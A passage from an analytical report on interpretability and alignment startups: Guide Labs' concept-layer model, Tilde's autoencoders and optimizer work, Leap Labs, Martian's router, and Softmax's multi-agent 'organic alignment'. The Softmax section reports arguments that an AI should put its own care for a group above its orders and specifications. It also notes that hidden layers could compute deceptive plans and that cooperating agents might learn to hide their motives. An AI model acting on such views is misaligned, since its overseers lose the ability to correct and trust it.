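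This is the best evidence Guide Labs has, because each pair of model families differed only in the concept layer. But the small models are an imperfect guide to large ones, because the concept layer made up about 89% of the parameters (adjustable numbers) in the smallest model and only 4% in Steerling-8B. That large share held back the smallest models, so models with concept layers appeared to improve faster with scale than they probably would at larger sizes. The researchers also reported no matching 8-billion-parameter model without a concept layer, so the layer's effect on performance at that size is an estimate.

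When Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B to follow instructions, its known and discovered concepts became more entangled, and the measure of their overlap rose from 1.55 to 2.86.

Testing whether Guide Labs' central claim holds for the most capable models would require a much larger training run. A run with a thousand times as much compute would cost around $400 million at the same price per chip-hour, so Guide Labs would need a frontier lab as a partner or far more money than it has raised.

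### Information that gets past the concepts

A concept can carry more information than its name suggests, a problem researchers call *concept leakage*. In Madsen and colleagues' example, a concept named "sports" also contains information about gender. The arithmetic would still correctly show how much that concept contributed to a word, but its name would mislead anyone reading the explanation.

This is a serious problem for lending, one of the company's original markets. A lender might suppress every concept related to race and still get decisions that depend on race, because the information could pass through a concept about neighbourhoods, a discovered concept or the residual.

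To limit leakage, Guide Labs replaced the model's own concept activations with the correct labels early in training, which left less opportunity for extra information to build up in them. It later did this only half the time, and it phased out the practice in the final stage because real users have no correct labels to supply. The separation measure can't rule out leakage, because it detects only simple, linear overlap between known and discovered concepts and doesn't test whether a name describes everything that a concept carries.

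The release post reported that over 84% of the contribution to each token came through the concept layer, a figure that later rose to 89%. This measure includes discovered concepts as well as known ones. If known concepts contributed one point to a score, discovered concepts seven and the residual one, the concept layer's share would be 89%, but only 11% of the score would come from concepts that people had named.

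The residual also matters more than the release post implied. Guide Labs found that removing it from the finished model had little effect on several benchmarks. But a smaller model trained without a residual from the start scored about 31% on a common-sense test, compared with 36% for a model that had one. Guessing would score 25%, so the model without a residual lost almost half of the advantage over chance, and Guide Labs kept the residual.

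In a post about the release on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, one reader worried that training on concept labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The design partly addresses this concern, because each concept's contribution is a term in the sum that produces the score. It is still uncertain whether a concept means what its name suggests.

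The concept layer also comes after 32 layers of ordinary processing. It can show that "pain medication" raised the score for "ibuprofen", but not why the model activated that concept. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't made the whole model understandable. This is probably the most important limit for alignment, because the earlier layers could compute a deceptive plan and the concept layer might reveal only the topics of the sentences the model wrote.

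### Steering compared with a written instruction

Users can also amplify a concept to push the model towards a topic, which Guide Labs calls *steering*. Madsen and colleagues tested this on 72 randomly chosen concepts. Another language model rated each passage from 0 to 2 on how clearly it expressed the concept and how well it was written. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, so it is low if either rating is low.

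| Method | Concept | Writing quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, after the main training run | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Written instruction, after the main training run | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after the main training run | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after further training that included practice | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering expressed the concepts more strongly but made the writing worse. Even after practice, it did no better overall than naming and describing the concept in the prompt had done earlier, and prompting costs less.

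Suppression is more promising, since telling a model to avoid something often fails, as SynthLabs found with its forbidden topics. Adebayo reported that suppressing the responsible concepts cut Steerling-8B's harmful outputs from 80% to 29%, a larger reduction than the company got by retraining the model on 10,000 labelled examples. Most businesses would still want a filter for the harmful outputs that remained.

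### The search for customers

Guide Labs originally aimed its pitch at medicine, lending and drug discovery. In a statement on its blog, dated 17 November 2024, it said a doctor would see why a model had made a diagnosis, a loan officer would check whether the model relied on race or gender, and a biologist would adjust the properties of a protein the model had designed. The company said it had already built an interpretable model with about a billion parameters and was looking for selected organisations to test it.

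Guide Labs released Steerling-8B's weights to the public for free in February 2026. It included code for running the model but not for training it, and asked anyone who wanted to train or fine-tune it to get in touch. The company could therefore attract users with a free model and charge for adapting it, although it has published no prices. By the time of the release, its list of uses had grown to include blocking copyrighted material and controlling what chatbots say about violence or drugs.

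In June 2026, the company launched a chatbot called Clarity as an invitation-only research preview. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) explains that users can click on part of an answer to see its concepts and similar training passages, then amplify or suppress a concept and compare the results. In one demonstration, the chatbot described a computer scientist as a man. After the user suppressed a concept called "Person-Role Nouns", the description became gender-neutral, and Plant and Guo wrote that this made them more confident in using the chatbot to support hiring. The demonstration is weak evidence for that use, because a neutral description doesn't show that the model would treat a man's and a woman's applications equally.

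Plant and Guo invited companies to become partners in developing interpretable AI for their own fields, but named no partners. In its profile on the website of Y Combinator, the startup programme it attended, Guide Labs offers an API, which lets developers' software send requests to the model. But Çelebi described API access in February 2026 as a future plan, so it is unclear whether developers could pay to use the model this way.

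Some outsiders have tried the free version. In *Can You See What's Inside?*, Morishige describes running it on a desktop AI computer at Classmethod, a Japanese technology company.

Potential customers have other ways to get explanations. *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026) presents two Barclays analysts who have their own method of monitoring AI through its internal workings. A bank with such staff may not need an outside supplier for interpretability. For simple decisions, it can also use a short list of rules. *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable* (Guillaud, 2026) reports the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril's view that such rule-based models are hard to sell because nobody will pay for a few conditions they could apply in their head. Guide Labs needs customers whose work is too complicated for simple rules and who would accept a weaker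 language model in return for better explanations.

Guide Labs was still publishing research on 29 October 2026, when it posted on its blog about running interpretable diffusion models. Its seed money would have run out in July on the heavier budget described earlier, so the company has probably spent more slowly, earned some income or raised money it hasn't announced.

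## Interpretability of existing models: Tilde, Leap Labs and Martian

Tilde, Leap Labs and Martian set out to explain existing AI models. By 2026, Tilde was mainly publishing better ways to train models, and Leap Labs was offering tools that look for patterns in scientific data. Martian's flagship product was a router, which sends each request to the cheapest AI model that can handle it well.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

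Tilde's early work used sparse autoencoders, which Goodfire also applied to the DNA model Evo 2. Many researchers think that a single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes neurons hard to interpret individually. A sparse autoencoder represents the neurons' combined activity as a much longer list of features, most of which are inactive at any moment. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one thing.

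At a given layer, a model represents each token as a list of numbers, x. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the list has 4,096 entries. The autoencoder turns x into a list of feature activations, f, and then tries to rebuild x from f:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The W and b terms are adjustable numbers, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero, which lets a feature be completely off. In a common version, training reduces this quantity:

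loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilt x. The second penalises active features, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose λ is 0.1. A description with an error of 10 and five active features, whose activations add up to 12, has a loss of 11.2. Another description uses 40 features, whose activations add up to 30, and cuts the error to 9, but its loss is 12.0. Training favours the five-feature description even though it is less accurate. Researchers also fix the length of each column of W_dec, since otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking every activation and enlarging the columns to match.

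The autoencoder learns features without labels, and researchers name each one afterwards by reading the text that activates it most strongly. A feature that responds to icing, sponge and birthday candles might be named "cake". *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses this example to illustrate steering. If software switches on the cake feature while a model is writing, the model starts to mention cake.

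To steer, the software changes x before the next layer receives it:

x′ = x + α dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the column of W_dec for feature i, and α sets the size and sign of the change. If the feature's activation is 4, setting α to −4 removes its contribution. The rest of x is unchanged, including anything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

In Guide Labs' model, every prediction passes through the concept layer. An ordinary model works without the autoencoder, which researchers attach later, so a feature's label is only a hypothesis about what the model is doing. Steering is one way to test that hypothesis.

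### Keeping regular expressions out of code

Tilde tried steering on a customer's problem in the December 2024 case study *Sieve*. Benchify, a software-testing startup, used language models to write *fuzz tests*, which run a piece of code on many varied inputs to find ones that break it. Benchify didn't want these tests to contain regular expressions, or regexes, but the models kept using them. A regex is a compact pattern for matching text. For example, \d{4} matches any four digits.

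*Sam Marks's Shortform*, a commentary by an interpretability researcher, reports that Benchify had already tried writing better prompts and asking a second model to rewrite the answers. The instructions were long and complicated, and changing them to prevent regexes made the model misbehave in other ways.

Tilde Research needed little computing to train its autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B. According to the company, it trained them on the model's activity at layers 8, 10 and 12 as the model processed a billion tokens of Python code and coding instructions. This took about nine hours on one Nvidia A100 chip, which would cost about $23 at the $2.50 per chip-hour assumed earlier.

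The researchers picked out features that were active when the model used regexes. While the model wrote a test, their software calculated only those features and shifted the model's activity along the matching directions by a corresponding amount. This took less computation than running the whole autoencoder for every token.

They compared this method with *supervised probes*. A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples, in this case code with and without regexes, and it also provides a direction for steering. Someone has to assemble those examples, whereas an autoencoder finds its features without labels.

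Karvonen and colleagues reported that the autoencoder methods showed "Pareto dominance" over the alternatives. That is, for any setting of a rival method, some setting of the autoencoder method does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. A company in Benchify's position has to balance removing regexes against damaging the rest of the code, so a method that does better on both is much more useful than one that suppresses regexes by making the model write badly.

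Marks said that, if its findings were true, the study was the first known use of sparse autoencoders on a problem encountered in practice. Marks was surprised that steering allowed finer control than a written instruction, and guessed that the problem would disappear with larger models because they would follow complicated instructions well enough. Marks also saw about a 30% chance that the researchers had been unlucky with their probe data, since someone skilled at generating artificial examples might have trained a better probe.

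Benchify could also have tested a simpler method than steering, which was to detect regexes with a short program, discard any block of code that contained one and ask the model to write it again. If a share p of blocks contain a regex and attempts are independent, the model needs an average of 1 ÷ (1 − p) attempts per block. That is 1.4 attempts when p is 30%, which most customers could afford, and ten when p is 90%. Steering is worth paying for only if the model produces the unwanted code very often or a fast answer matters a great deal.

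Benchify had not put the method into production when the researchers discussed the study online, because it was prioritising parts of its software unrelated to machine learning. Tilde had built the demonstration with a general-purpose library that was probably too slow for commercial use. The study is good evidence that Benchify had a problem interpretability could help with, but not that it would pay for the solution. Other companies could also benefit from the low training cost, since Tilde released the autoencoders under a licence that let anyone use them commercially.

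Later research gave mixed support to the idea of selling this kind of control. On AxBench, a 2025 test of steering methods, sparse autoencoders did worse than a set of simple baselines. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly disputed this, arguing that the test had underrated autoencoders and that they can beat those baselines. A feature that people can easily understand may still be poor for steering, so *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* examined 90 autoencoders across three language models.

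If steering outperforms prompts, probes and filters only on some problems, a supplier has to test it against them for each new customer. That is closer to consulting than to selling software, and venture investors usually want a product the company can sell many times without repeating the work.

### Tilde's move into training

According to Distill Intelligence, Tilde published a position piece arguing that understanding models mechanistically makes new architectures (overall model designs) and capabilities possible. This argument implies a different customer for interpretability, because better architectures are useful to people who train models, and they may care more about speed and cost than about explanations.

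Tilde's releases include MoMoE, free software for *mixture-of-experts* models. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. A layer that uses four of its 64 experts does a sixteenth of the computation needed to run them all. But moving data between experts and storing intermediate results for training still take time and memory.

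Distill Intelligence reports that MoMoE ran models up to 70% faster than existing software, trained them up to 20% faster, and used up to 90% less memory. Training 20% faster would shorten a 24-day run to 20 days, which would interest any developer with a large computing bill. These were the best results, though, and a typical user would gain less.

The lead ended when other researchers released a free program that ran between 1.87 and 4.04 times as fast as earlier ones, including MoMoE. They designed it for models with many small experts, where moving data takes up more of the running time. Customers can easily compare the efficiency of such software, so they have little reason to stay with a supplier that has fallen behind.

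### How Aurora keeps neurons alive

A more recent Tilde project shows how studying a model's internals can lead to a better way to train it. *Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026) examined models trained with Muon, a popular *optimizer*. An optimizer is the algorithm that adjusts a model's internal numbers after each batch of text. The paper found that Muon could leave some neurons permanently inactive.

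The problem arises in matrices, or grids of numbers, that have one row for each neuron and more rows than columns. Muon combines recent suggested changes into a matrix M and splits it into three parts:

M = UΣVᵀ

U and V contain the directions of the suggested changes, and Σ contains their strengths. Muon discards the strengths and changes the model in proportion to UVᵀ, so that a few strong directions can't dominate the others. The columns of UVᵀ are perpendicular and have length one, but its rows can have very different lengths.

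A small matrix of changes might have four rows, one for each neuron, and two columns. Each column has a squared length of one, so the squared lengths of the four rows must add up to two. If they are 0.90, 0.80, 0.29 and 0.01, the first neuron receives a change of length 0.95 and the last one a change of only 0.10. Because the last neuron hardly changes, it contributes little to the output, which makes its next suggested change small too. Over thousands of steps, this loop can leave the neuron dead.

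Rescaling every row to the same length after Muon's calculation is an obvious remedy, but it leaves the columns no longer perpendicular. Dewulf and colleagues found that keeping the columns closer to perpendicular reduces prediction error. In a model with 340 million parameters, error on unseen text fell from 2.607 with the least precise version of Muon's calculation to 2.577 with a nearly exact one.

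Aurora alternates between the two requirements, rescaling the rows and then making the columns perpendicular again, and repeats this two or three times. In the example, every row's squared length would approach 0.5, so all four neurons would change by about 0.71.

The researchers also looked for dead neurons in models that other companies had trained with Muon. In Essential AI's Rnj-1, about 5,630 of 524,288 neurons (1.1%) met their criteria, most of them in the first ten layers. In the first layer of another model, Laguna-XS.2, nearly 29% did. Almost all of these neurons were dead on ordinary text, mathematics and computer code alike, so the choice of test text doesn't explain their inactivity. Dewulf and colleagues called this evidence preliminary because they had only the finished models, not the original training data.

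To test Aurora, they trained models of two sizes on 100 billion tokens each and compared their scores on eight benchmarks.

| Model size | Optimizer | Average of all eight | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million parameters | Muon | 45.6% | 24.7% | 48.6% |
| 340 million parameters | Aurora | 46.4% | 24.0% | 49.6% |
| 1.1 billion parameters | Muon | 56.0% | 29.7% | 59.7% |
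| 1.1 billion parameters | Aurora | 57.2% | 38.8% | 59.8% |

The larger Aurora model scored 9.1 points higher than the Muon model on MMLU, but the two were practically level on the other seven benchmarks. MMLU offers four answers to each question, so guessing would score 25%, and small models can gain a lot by learning to handle the multiple-choice format. The gap may therefore overstate how much more the Aurora model knew.

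Aurora slowed training of the larger model by less than 2% on a machine with eight chips, compared with 24% to 37% on a single chip. Combined with another method, it set a record in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible.

In May, Langford (2026) proposed adding Aurora to Dion, Microsoft's collection of optimizers, which is a good sign that specialists outside Tilde found the method useful. But Tilde gives the code away, so AI labs can adopt it without paying.

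Other recent projects on Tilde's GitHub page are also for building models, including tools for reinforcement learning and for *linear attention*. The attention mechanism in an ordinary language model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons, whereas with linear attention the work only doubles.

Tilde was still publishing in June 2026, when it released the five-author Aurora paper. It has no publicly known paying customers. Its research could lead to consulting, licensed software or a model of its own, but it could also make the team attractive to a larger lab, as happened with Goodfire.

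### Leap Labs' universal engine

Leap Labs wanted to avoid building a new explanation tool for every kind of model. In *Introducing Leap Labs, an AI interpretability startup*, the company promised methods that would make few assumptions about a model's architecture or data type and would produce consistent explanations whatever random seed they used. Sparse autoencoders often produce different explanations when the seed changes, and researchers have to train a new one for each model and layer they want to study.

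Earlier research by the company's founder, Jessica Rumbelow, suggests how such an engine could work. One technique starts with an answer and searches for the input that makes a model most likely to give it:

x* = the input x that maximises p(answer | x)

The software begins with a rough input, calculates which small changes would make a given answer more likely, makes them, and repeats. Training uses the same kind of calculation but changes the model instead of the input. If the image a classifier scored highest as "husky" were mostly snow, its developer would know, even without test photos, that the classifier had learned the wrong thing. The technique works on many kinds of neural network, provided the user can calculate how changes to the input affect the output.

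Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins also used a version of this technique on language models and came across *glitch tokens*, pieces of text that made the models behave strangely. The best known is "SolidGoldMagikarp", which some versions of GPT-3 could not repeat when asked. ARM Fund cites the pair's findings as a reason for Rumbelow's grant. The pair exposed a flaw in a widely used model, but OpenAI could read about it for free in their blog post.

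### From explaining models to exploring data

Leap Labs later released PIZZA, a free tool for estimating which parts of a prompt led a language model to its answer. In the announcement, the team already described its main work as using interpretability to speed up scientific discovery from data. *Leap Labs*, a profile by the venture firm Speedinvest, now describes the company's product as automated data exploration for scientific research and doesn't mention AI safety.

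Rumbelow gave a personal reason for the change in a LessWrong post under the account name Jessica Mary. Rumbelow saw the real promise of AI as "massively accelerated scientific discovery", including better medicine and much longer lives, rather than chatbots and video generators, though these might seem magical.

The change also makes the commercial value of an explanation clearer. Explaining how a model recognises dogs mostly helps its developer, while explaining how a model predicts which batteries will fail may reveal something about batteries that nobody knew.

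Suppose a manufacturer has records of 1,000 battery cells, of which 100 failed early. A model learns to predict the failures from twenty measurements taken in the factory. An interpretability tool shows that the model predicts an especially high risk of failure for cells coated at a high temperature in dry air. Of the 60 cells that fit this description, 45 failed, a rate of 75%, compared with 6% for the other cells. An engineer who checked temperature and humidity separately could easily have missed the combination.

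The pattern might still be a coincidence. Twenty measurements form 190 pairs. If none of the pairs had any real effect and the manufacturer tested each one at the usual 5% significance level, it should expect nine or ten false discoveries. Testing larger combinations would produce many more. Even a genuine pattern might have another cause, such as one faulty machine that happened to run on hot, dry days. The manufacturer would need new data, and preferably an experiment, before it changed anything.

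This is why the launch post's demand for consistent results matters commercially. A scientist can't risk spending six months in the laboratory on a pattern that disappears when somebody reruns the software. But reproducibility isn't enough, because a tool can perfectly explain a model that has learned a quirk of the data.

Potential buyers could instead hire statisticians, use simpler models that need no separate explanation, or ask an AI agent to write and run the analysis. Leap Labs has to find useful patterns that these methods miss and then persuade buyers that it didn't find them by luck.

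It is unclear whether the industrial pilot that Leap Labs was negotiating at the time of The AI Conference's startup contest became a paid contract. Speedinvest lists Leap Labs as having one to ten employees and no open jobs, which is consistent with a small company that is still operating but is little evidence of how much it sells.

Rumbelow had planned since the first grant to use commercial work to fund research. Open Philanthropy's later grant was specifically for interpretability that works on any model. Scientific customers could still support that research, because a method that explains a battery model might also explain a language model, but they have no particular reason to pay for work on language models.

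### How Martian's research became a router

Martian began selling its research much earlier. Its founders, Shriyash Upadhyay and Etan Ginsberg, told Cerebral Valley that they wanted to build a more interpretable alternative to the *transformer*, the architecture behind most large language models. They described the router, released in March 2023, as their first step, so they did not turn to it only after years of trying to sell explanations.

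Interpretability is relevant to routing because anyone who fully understood a model could predict its answer to a question without running it. A router needs only a small part of that ability, since it just has to predict which models would answer well enough. According to Maginative's *Martian Emerges from Stealth with $9M Seed Funding*, Martian built its router on a technique called Model Mapping, which converts opaque neural networks into more interpretable forms.

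For each request, a router of this kind estimates every model's chance of giving a good answer and picks the cheapest one above a chosen threshold. The following numbers are invented:

| Model | Price per request | Chance of translating a menu well | Chance of checking a contract well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $0.002 | 97% | 55% |
| Medium | $0.010 | 98% | 82% |
| Large | $0.030 | 99% | 95% |

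With a threshold of 90%, the router would send the menu to the small model and the contract to the large one.

A customer that sent a million such requests to the large model would pay $30,000. If the router sent 700,000 of them to the small model, the customer would pay $1,400 for those and $9,000 for the rest. The total would be $10,400, or 65% less, before Martian's fee.

Mistakes can cancel the saving. If the small model gave 50,000 bad answers that the large model would have avoided, the customer would lose money if each mistake cost more than 39 cents. A router therefore suits summarising product reviews better than giving medical advice.

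On its early homepage, Martian advertised savings of 20% to 97%. At the prices in the example, even sending every request to the small model would save only 93%. A 97% saving is possible only if the cheap model costs no more than 3% as much as the expensive one and the customer had been using the expensive one almost entirely for easy work. A customer that had already chosen the right model for each task would save much less.

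The company also said its router outperformed GPT-4 on 91.8% of the tasks in OpenAI's public collection of tests, according to Plushcap's *Introducing Martian*. A router can do this even if GPT-4 is the best single model, because other models correctly answer some questions that GPT-4 gets wrong. Suppose the best model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and a weaker one can answer ten of the remaining 20. A perfect router would get 90 right. A more realistic one might send six of those ten to the weaker model, but also send it three questions that only the best model can answer, for a score of 83. The 91.8% figure doesn't show how much better the router did on the tasks where it beat GPT-4.

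OpenAI has never released GPT-4's weights, so Martian could not have examined the model's internal workings. The router's predictions about GPT-4 must have come from the model's answers to earlier questions, which an ordinary classifier can also learn from. Martian's research may have improved the predictions, but a router that works well doesn't prove that the company understands how the models work.

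### Martian's other products and its rivals

Martian has since added products for companies that use several models. Its website offers a gateway that connects to hundreds of models through one interface, and a tool that evaluates how well they perform on a customer's tasks. Another product, Airlock, checks whether a newly released model meets a company's compliance rules. This addresses a common problem in large businesses, where staff want each new model immediately but lawyers may need weeks to approve it.

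Martian has kept more of its original agenda than its main product suggests. It runs an AI safety research lab that builds simplified representations of models, which are meant to preserve information about the models' accuracy and ethical behaviour. The lab's other projects include K-Steering, a way to steer several aspects of a model's behaviour at once, and a set of interpretability challenges for researchers.

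Accenture Ventures invested in Martian in 2024, linking it to a consulting firm with many large clients. The investment may have led to sales, but Martian has not published its revenue.

Competition has grown since then. Axios' *AI startup TrustedRouter raises $1.25 million* (2026) called the investment the latest example of Silicon Valley's "obsession with routing". TrustedRouter processed more than a billion tokens in one day about three months after opening to the public.

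Routers may keep only a small part of what customers spend through them. If tokens cost an average of $1 per million and the router charged a 5% fee, a billion tokens would bring in $50. At that fee, customers would need to spend about $1.46 billion a year on models through the router for it to earn the $73 million in revenue calculated earlier for a tenfold return on Guide Labs. Falling model prices make this harder because they leave less to save on each request.

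### Why explanations were not the main product

The three companies' stated reasons had more to do with what they hoped to build than with customers turning them down. Tilde presented understanding models as a route to better ones, and Rumbelow wanted to speed up science. Ginsberg said in Martian's launch announcement that the company made every language model more useful by letting businesses benefit from all of them.

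Another reason is commercial. An explanation is valuable to a customer mainly when it changes a decision, and the customer can usually buy the improved decision directly. Benchify wanted tests without regexes, and a label for the feature that produced the regexes was useful only because it helped Tilde remove them. Martian's customers similarly want good answers at a low price, and they can get them without knowing why the router chose a particular model.

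Some customers, such as lenders that have to justify their decisions, need the explanation itself. But explanations of large existing models may not yet be reliable enough for this. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* concludes that maps of model features have generally failed to beat simpler methods in practical work such as detecting lies. Even Goodfire, which has used autoencoder features to detect personal data for Rakuten, acknowledges that the practical value of these features for such tasks is contested.

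Commercial pressure can't be the whole explanation, because researchers who didn't need customers made a similar change. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes how his team at Google DeepMind gave up its ambition to reverse-engineer models completely. The team now chooses safety problems in current models and measures whether interpretability helps solve them.

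## Multi-agent games and training environments: Softmax

Softmax studies how AI agents learn to cooperate by putting many of them into games together. The company believes agents that stay aligned with one another will also stay aligned with people, but it has published no experiment that tests this. AI labs spend heavily on simulated worlds for training, though no lab has publicly said it buys them from Softmax.

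### Belonging to a larger whole

Softmax's *Align to flourish*, a mission statement from April 2025, describes alignment as sharing fundamental goals. It calls alignment *organic* when individuals depend on one another and adopt the goal of keeping the whole group healthy. A liver cell and a muscle cell, for example, do different work, but both help keep the same body alive. Softmax thinks people form families, companies and nations in a similar way, mostly by intuition, and it wants a mathematical theory of the process.

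Most AI labs instead try to make a model obey written rules or its user's intentions. Softmax argues that this hierarchical kind of alignment works until the rules or the person giving the orders is wrong, which becomes more likely as the AI gets smarter. Control would then be less reliable for more capable systems, which need it more.

Shear made the same case in *AI alignment, with Emmett Shear*, an episode of the Complex Systems podcast recorded in July 2025. He gave the example of a work-to-rule strike, in which employees do exactly what their instructions require and the organisation stops functioning, because no instructions fit every situation. He also thought it dangerous for a very powerful AI to do whatever its user wants, since some users want chemical weapons. He preferred the example of American soldiers. He believes most of them follow orders because they care about the country,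 and would put the country before their orders if the two conflicted.

According to Shear, a cell serves its body without knowing it, a dog seems to enjoy belonging to its pack, and a person can also decide which groups to join, leave or strengthen. Shear wants AI to reach at least the human level. It would need to model itself, its groups and their other members, and to want to remain part of those groups.

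Shear's plan depends on *continual learning*, because an AI can't keep learning its place in a family or a company if its developer freezes it after training. But a network that keeps learning may suddenly lose what it knew (catastrophic forgetting) or start giving the same kind of response to everything. Shear said nobody knew how to prevent these failures indefinitely. He expected many AIs with limited lifespans, each attached to its own surroundings, instead of one model that serves everyone.

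### Objections and Shear's replies

The podcast's host, Patrick McKenzie, raised cancer as an example of cells that don't serve the body. Shear replied that cancer is the exception. Most cells stay in their roles, damaged ones often destroy themselves, and the immune system deals with the few that fail, as police do in a society where most people don't want to be criminals. If there were many separate AIs, the others would still be there when one went wrong.

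This defence works only if stopping a rogue AI's attack is not much harder than carrying it out. An immune system can often take days to clear an infection, but an AI that released an engineered virus might do irreversible harm before others could respond. Another weakness of the analogy with cells is that AI agents and people have no built-in common interest. Nearly all the cells in a body carry the same genes, so a liver cell that leaves no descendants still helps to pass on copies of its genes.

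Shear fully accepted a different objection. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Alignment first intelligence later*, a reader wanted AI that followed a specification precisely and let its developers correct it, and couldn't see how training in simulated worlds would produce this. Shear agreed that the resulting AI would never match a fixed specification. He thought any written account of good behaviour was a simplified model that would fail in sufficiently unfamiliar situations, including superhuman AI. He also argued that an AI that simply obeyed people would eventually carry out a mistaken or malicious order. He concluded that an AI could be safe only if it saw itself as part of human civilisation and chose to care about it.

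The reader still thought that an AI could both endorse its values and follow a specification. Giving up the specification also makes the result harder to sell, because a customer can test whether a model follows a rule but can't as easily tell whether it cares about people or has only learned that acting as if it cares is rewarded.

Another reader pointed out that human societies, which Softmax treats as examples of organic alignment, produced Stalin and Mao. The reader added that AIs might cooperate well among themselves and come to see people as parasites, and had found nothing from Softmax about either danger. On the podcast, Shear said that people would have to treat AIs as members of the group, because AIs treated as slaves would correctly conclude that they were outside it. In *Red Button, Blue Button*, a later essay for Softmax, Agarwal (2026) acknowledged that human societies had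 produced mass slavery and factory farming, and that competing AI agents might quickly get better at betrayal and at hiding their motives.

Softmax's central claim, according to its *Who we are*, is that agents that stay aligned with us are "the kinds that stay aligned with each other". Factory farming is an especially awkward example for the company because people cooperate on a huge scale to run it, at the animals' expense. Skill at cooperating within a group evidently doesn't guarantee good treatment of outsiders.

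### How the agents learn together

In 2025 Softmax worked with small reinforcement learning agents that were not based on language models, according to TBPN Digest. Many of these agents learned at the same time in a large simulation. This is harder than learning to play against a fixed opponent, because each agent's behaviour is part of the others' environment, and a strategy that works may fail once the other agents change.

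Standard training is meant to get a model to settle on a good solution, but Softmax wants to delay this. If two agents quickly find that one should always go left and the other right, each has learned a routine that works only with that partner. Shear wanted agents to keep exploring different ways of interacting for as long as possible, which requires careful design of the simulated world. Existing software was poorly suited to large groups of agents that learn as they act, so much of the company's early work was on infrastructure.

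According to its mission statement, Softmax first wants to get small groups of agents to align with one another. It would then treat each successful group as a larger, more capable agent and have those agents learn to work together, repeating the cycle until the agents could join groups that include people.

To carry out this plan, researchers would need a way to tell when a collection of agents had become a whole. Shear said that Softmax had sponsored Erik Hoel's research on *causal emergence*, which estimates how much each level of a system explains its behaviour. For example, the method would estimate what share of a person's actions is explained by biology, by family and by society. Shear said the method still needed too much computing to be practical.

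Academics also study cooperation between AI agents. Conitzer and Oesterheld's *Foundations of Cooperative AI* proposes developing a game theory for highly advanced agents, which differ in some ways from the players game theory usually describes. Their agenda has much the same goal as Softmax's early stages, but it doesn't depend on a comparison with cells.

### Cogs vs Clips

Softmax's main public test is the Alignment League Benchmark, a planned series of games that measure how well an agent works with others. In the first game, Cogs vs Clips, a team of AI agents called Cogs competes for territory with automated opponents called Clips. According to *CoGames*, Softmax's guide to the software, the map contains junctions that either side can hold, and the Cogs earn a reward at every time step in proportion to the territory they control.

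An agent takes on one of four roles by collecting equipment at a station:

- Miners gather resources.
- Aligners capture neutral junctions, at a cost of one heart and one unit of influence each.
- Scramblers disrupt junctions held by the Clips, at a cost of one heart each.
- Scouts are the fourth role, with abilities of their own.

Taking a junction from the Clips therefore requires a Scrambler and then an Aligner, and uses up two of the team's hearts and one unit of influence. A team of only Miners would have plenty of resources but no territory, while a team of only Aligners would soon run out of resources.

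Each agent sees only part of the map. According to Softmax's *The Alignment League Benchmark*, agents can communicate only by moving around and displaying a few symbols, such as a heart. A good player has to guess what its teammates are trying to do and make its own intentions easy to read.

### Scoring a teammate

An agent can get a high team score simply by having strong teammates. The benchmark therefore assigns agents to teams at random and compares teams that include a particular agent with teams that don't. The result is the agent's *value over replacement policy*, or VORP, where a policy is the program that chooses an agent's actions:

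VORP = average team score with the agent − average team score without it

Suppose teams have four members and the pool contains dozens of existing agents, including A, B, C and D. The table shows invented scores for two newcomers, X and Y, with the same sets of teammates. It also shows each team's average score when an existing agent other than A, B, C or D takes the fourth place.

| Teammates | Average score with other existing agents | Score with X | Score with Y |
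|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 62 | 55 |
| A, B, D | 50 | 56 | 44 |
| A, C, D | 40 | 50 | 37 |
| B, C, D | 30 | 40 | 28 |
| Average | 45 | 52 | 41 |
| VORP | – | +7 | −4 |

X improves every team, especially the weak ones. Y makes every team worse, perhaps because it hoards resources. If Y had played only with A, B and C, and X only with B, C and D, Y would have looked 15 points better than X, an error that shuffling the teams corrects.

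New agents start in a qualifying pool, and those that score above a threshold move to a competition pool. An agent's VORP depends on which other agents are in the pool. If stronger agents raised the average for teams without X to 50 and X's teams averaged 53, X's VORP would fall to 3 even though X had not changed. VORP also depends on the conventions the other agents use. If they show a heart to ask for resources and a newcomer shows one to announce an attack, the newcomer's teams will probably do badly, although either convention would work if everyone used it.

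The benchmark is a sensible measure of teamwork but a limited one of alignment, because the game gives every agent on a team the same goal. An agent can do well without caring about its teammates, so long as helping them raises the score. This resembles the CoinRun problem, in which getting the coin and going right earned the same reward. A game would have to let agents gain by betraying their team to distinguish a loyal agent from an opportunist. Softmax plans to add human players and to make later games in which agents have to develop shared goals.

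### The red and blue buttons

Agarwal's April 2026 essay is the closest thing Softmax has published to a result about today's language models. It discusses an online poll in which everyone presses a red or a blue button. If more than half press blue, everyone survives. Otherwise only those who pressed red survive.

Agarwal compared answers from Claude, ChatGPT and Grok, including versions of the same models that reasoned by different amounts. Models that answered quickly often chose blue. Those that reasoned at length, or had heavy training on formal problems, more often chose red, because it guarantees survival whatever others do. Agarwal thought the difference might come from training. Developers train assistants to be helpful and then train them on mathematics and code, which rewards them for ignoring the emotional framing and solving the formal problem.

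The essay calls these results inconclusive because small changes to the question can change the answer. It does not report how often each model chose each button.

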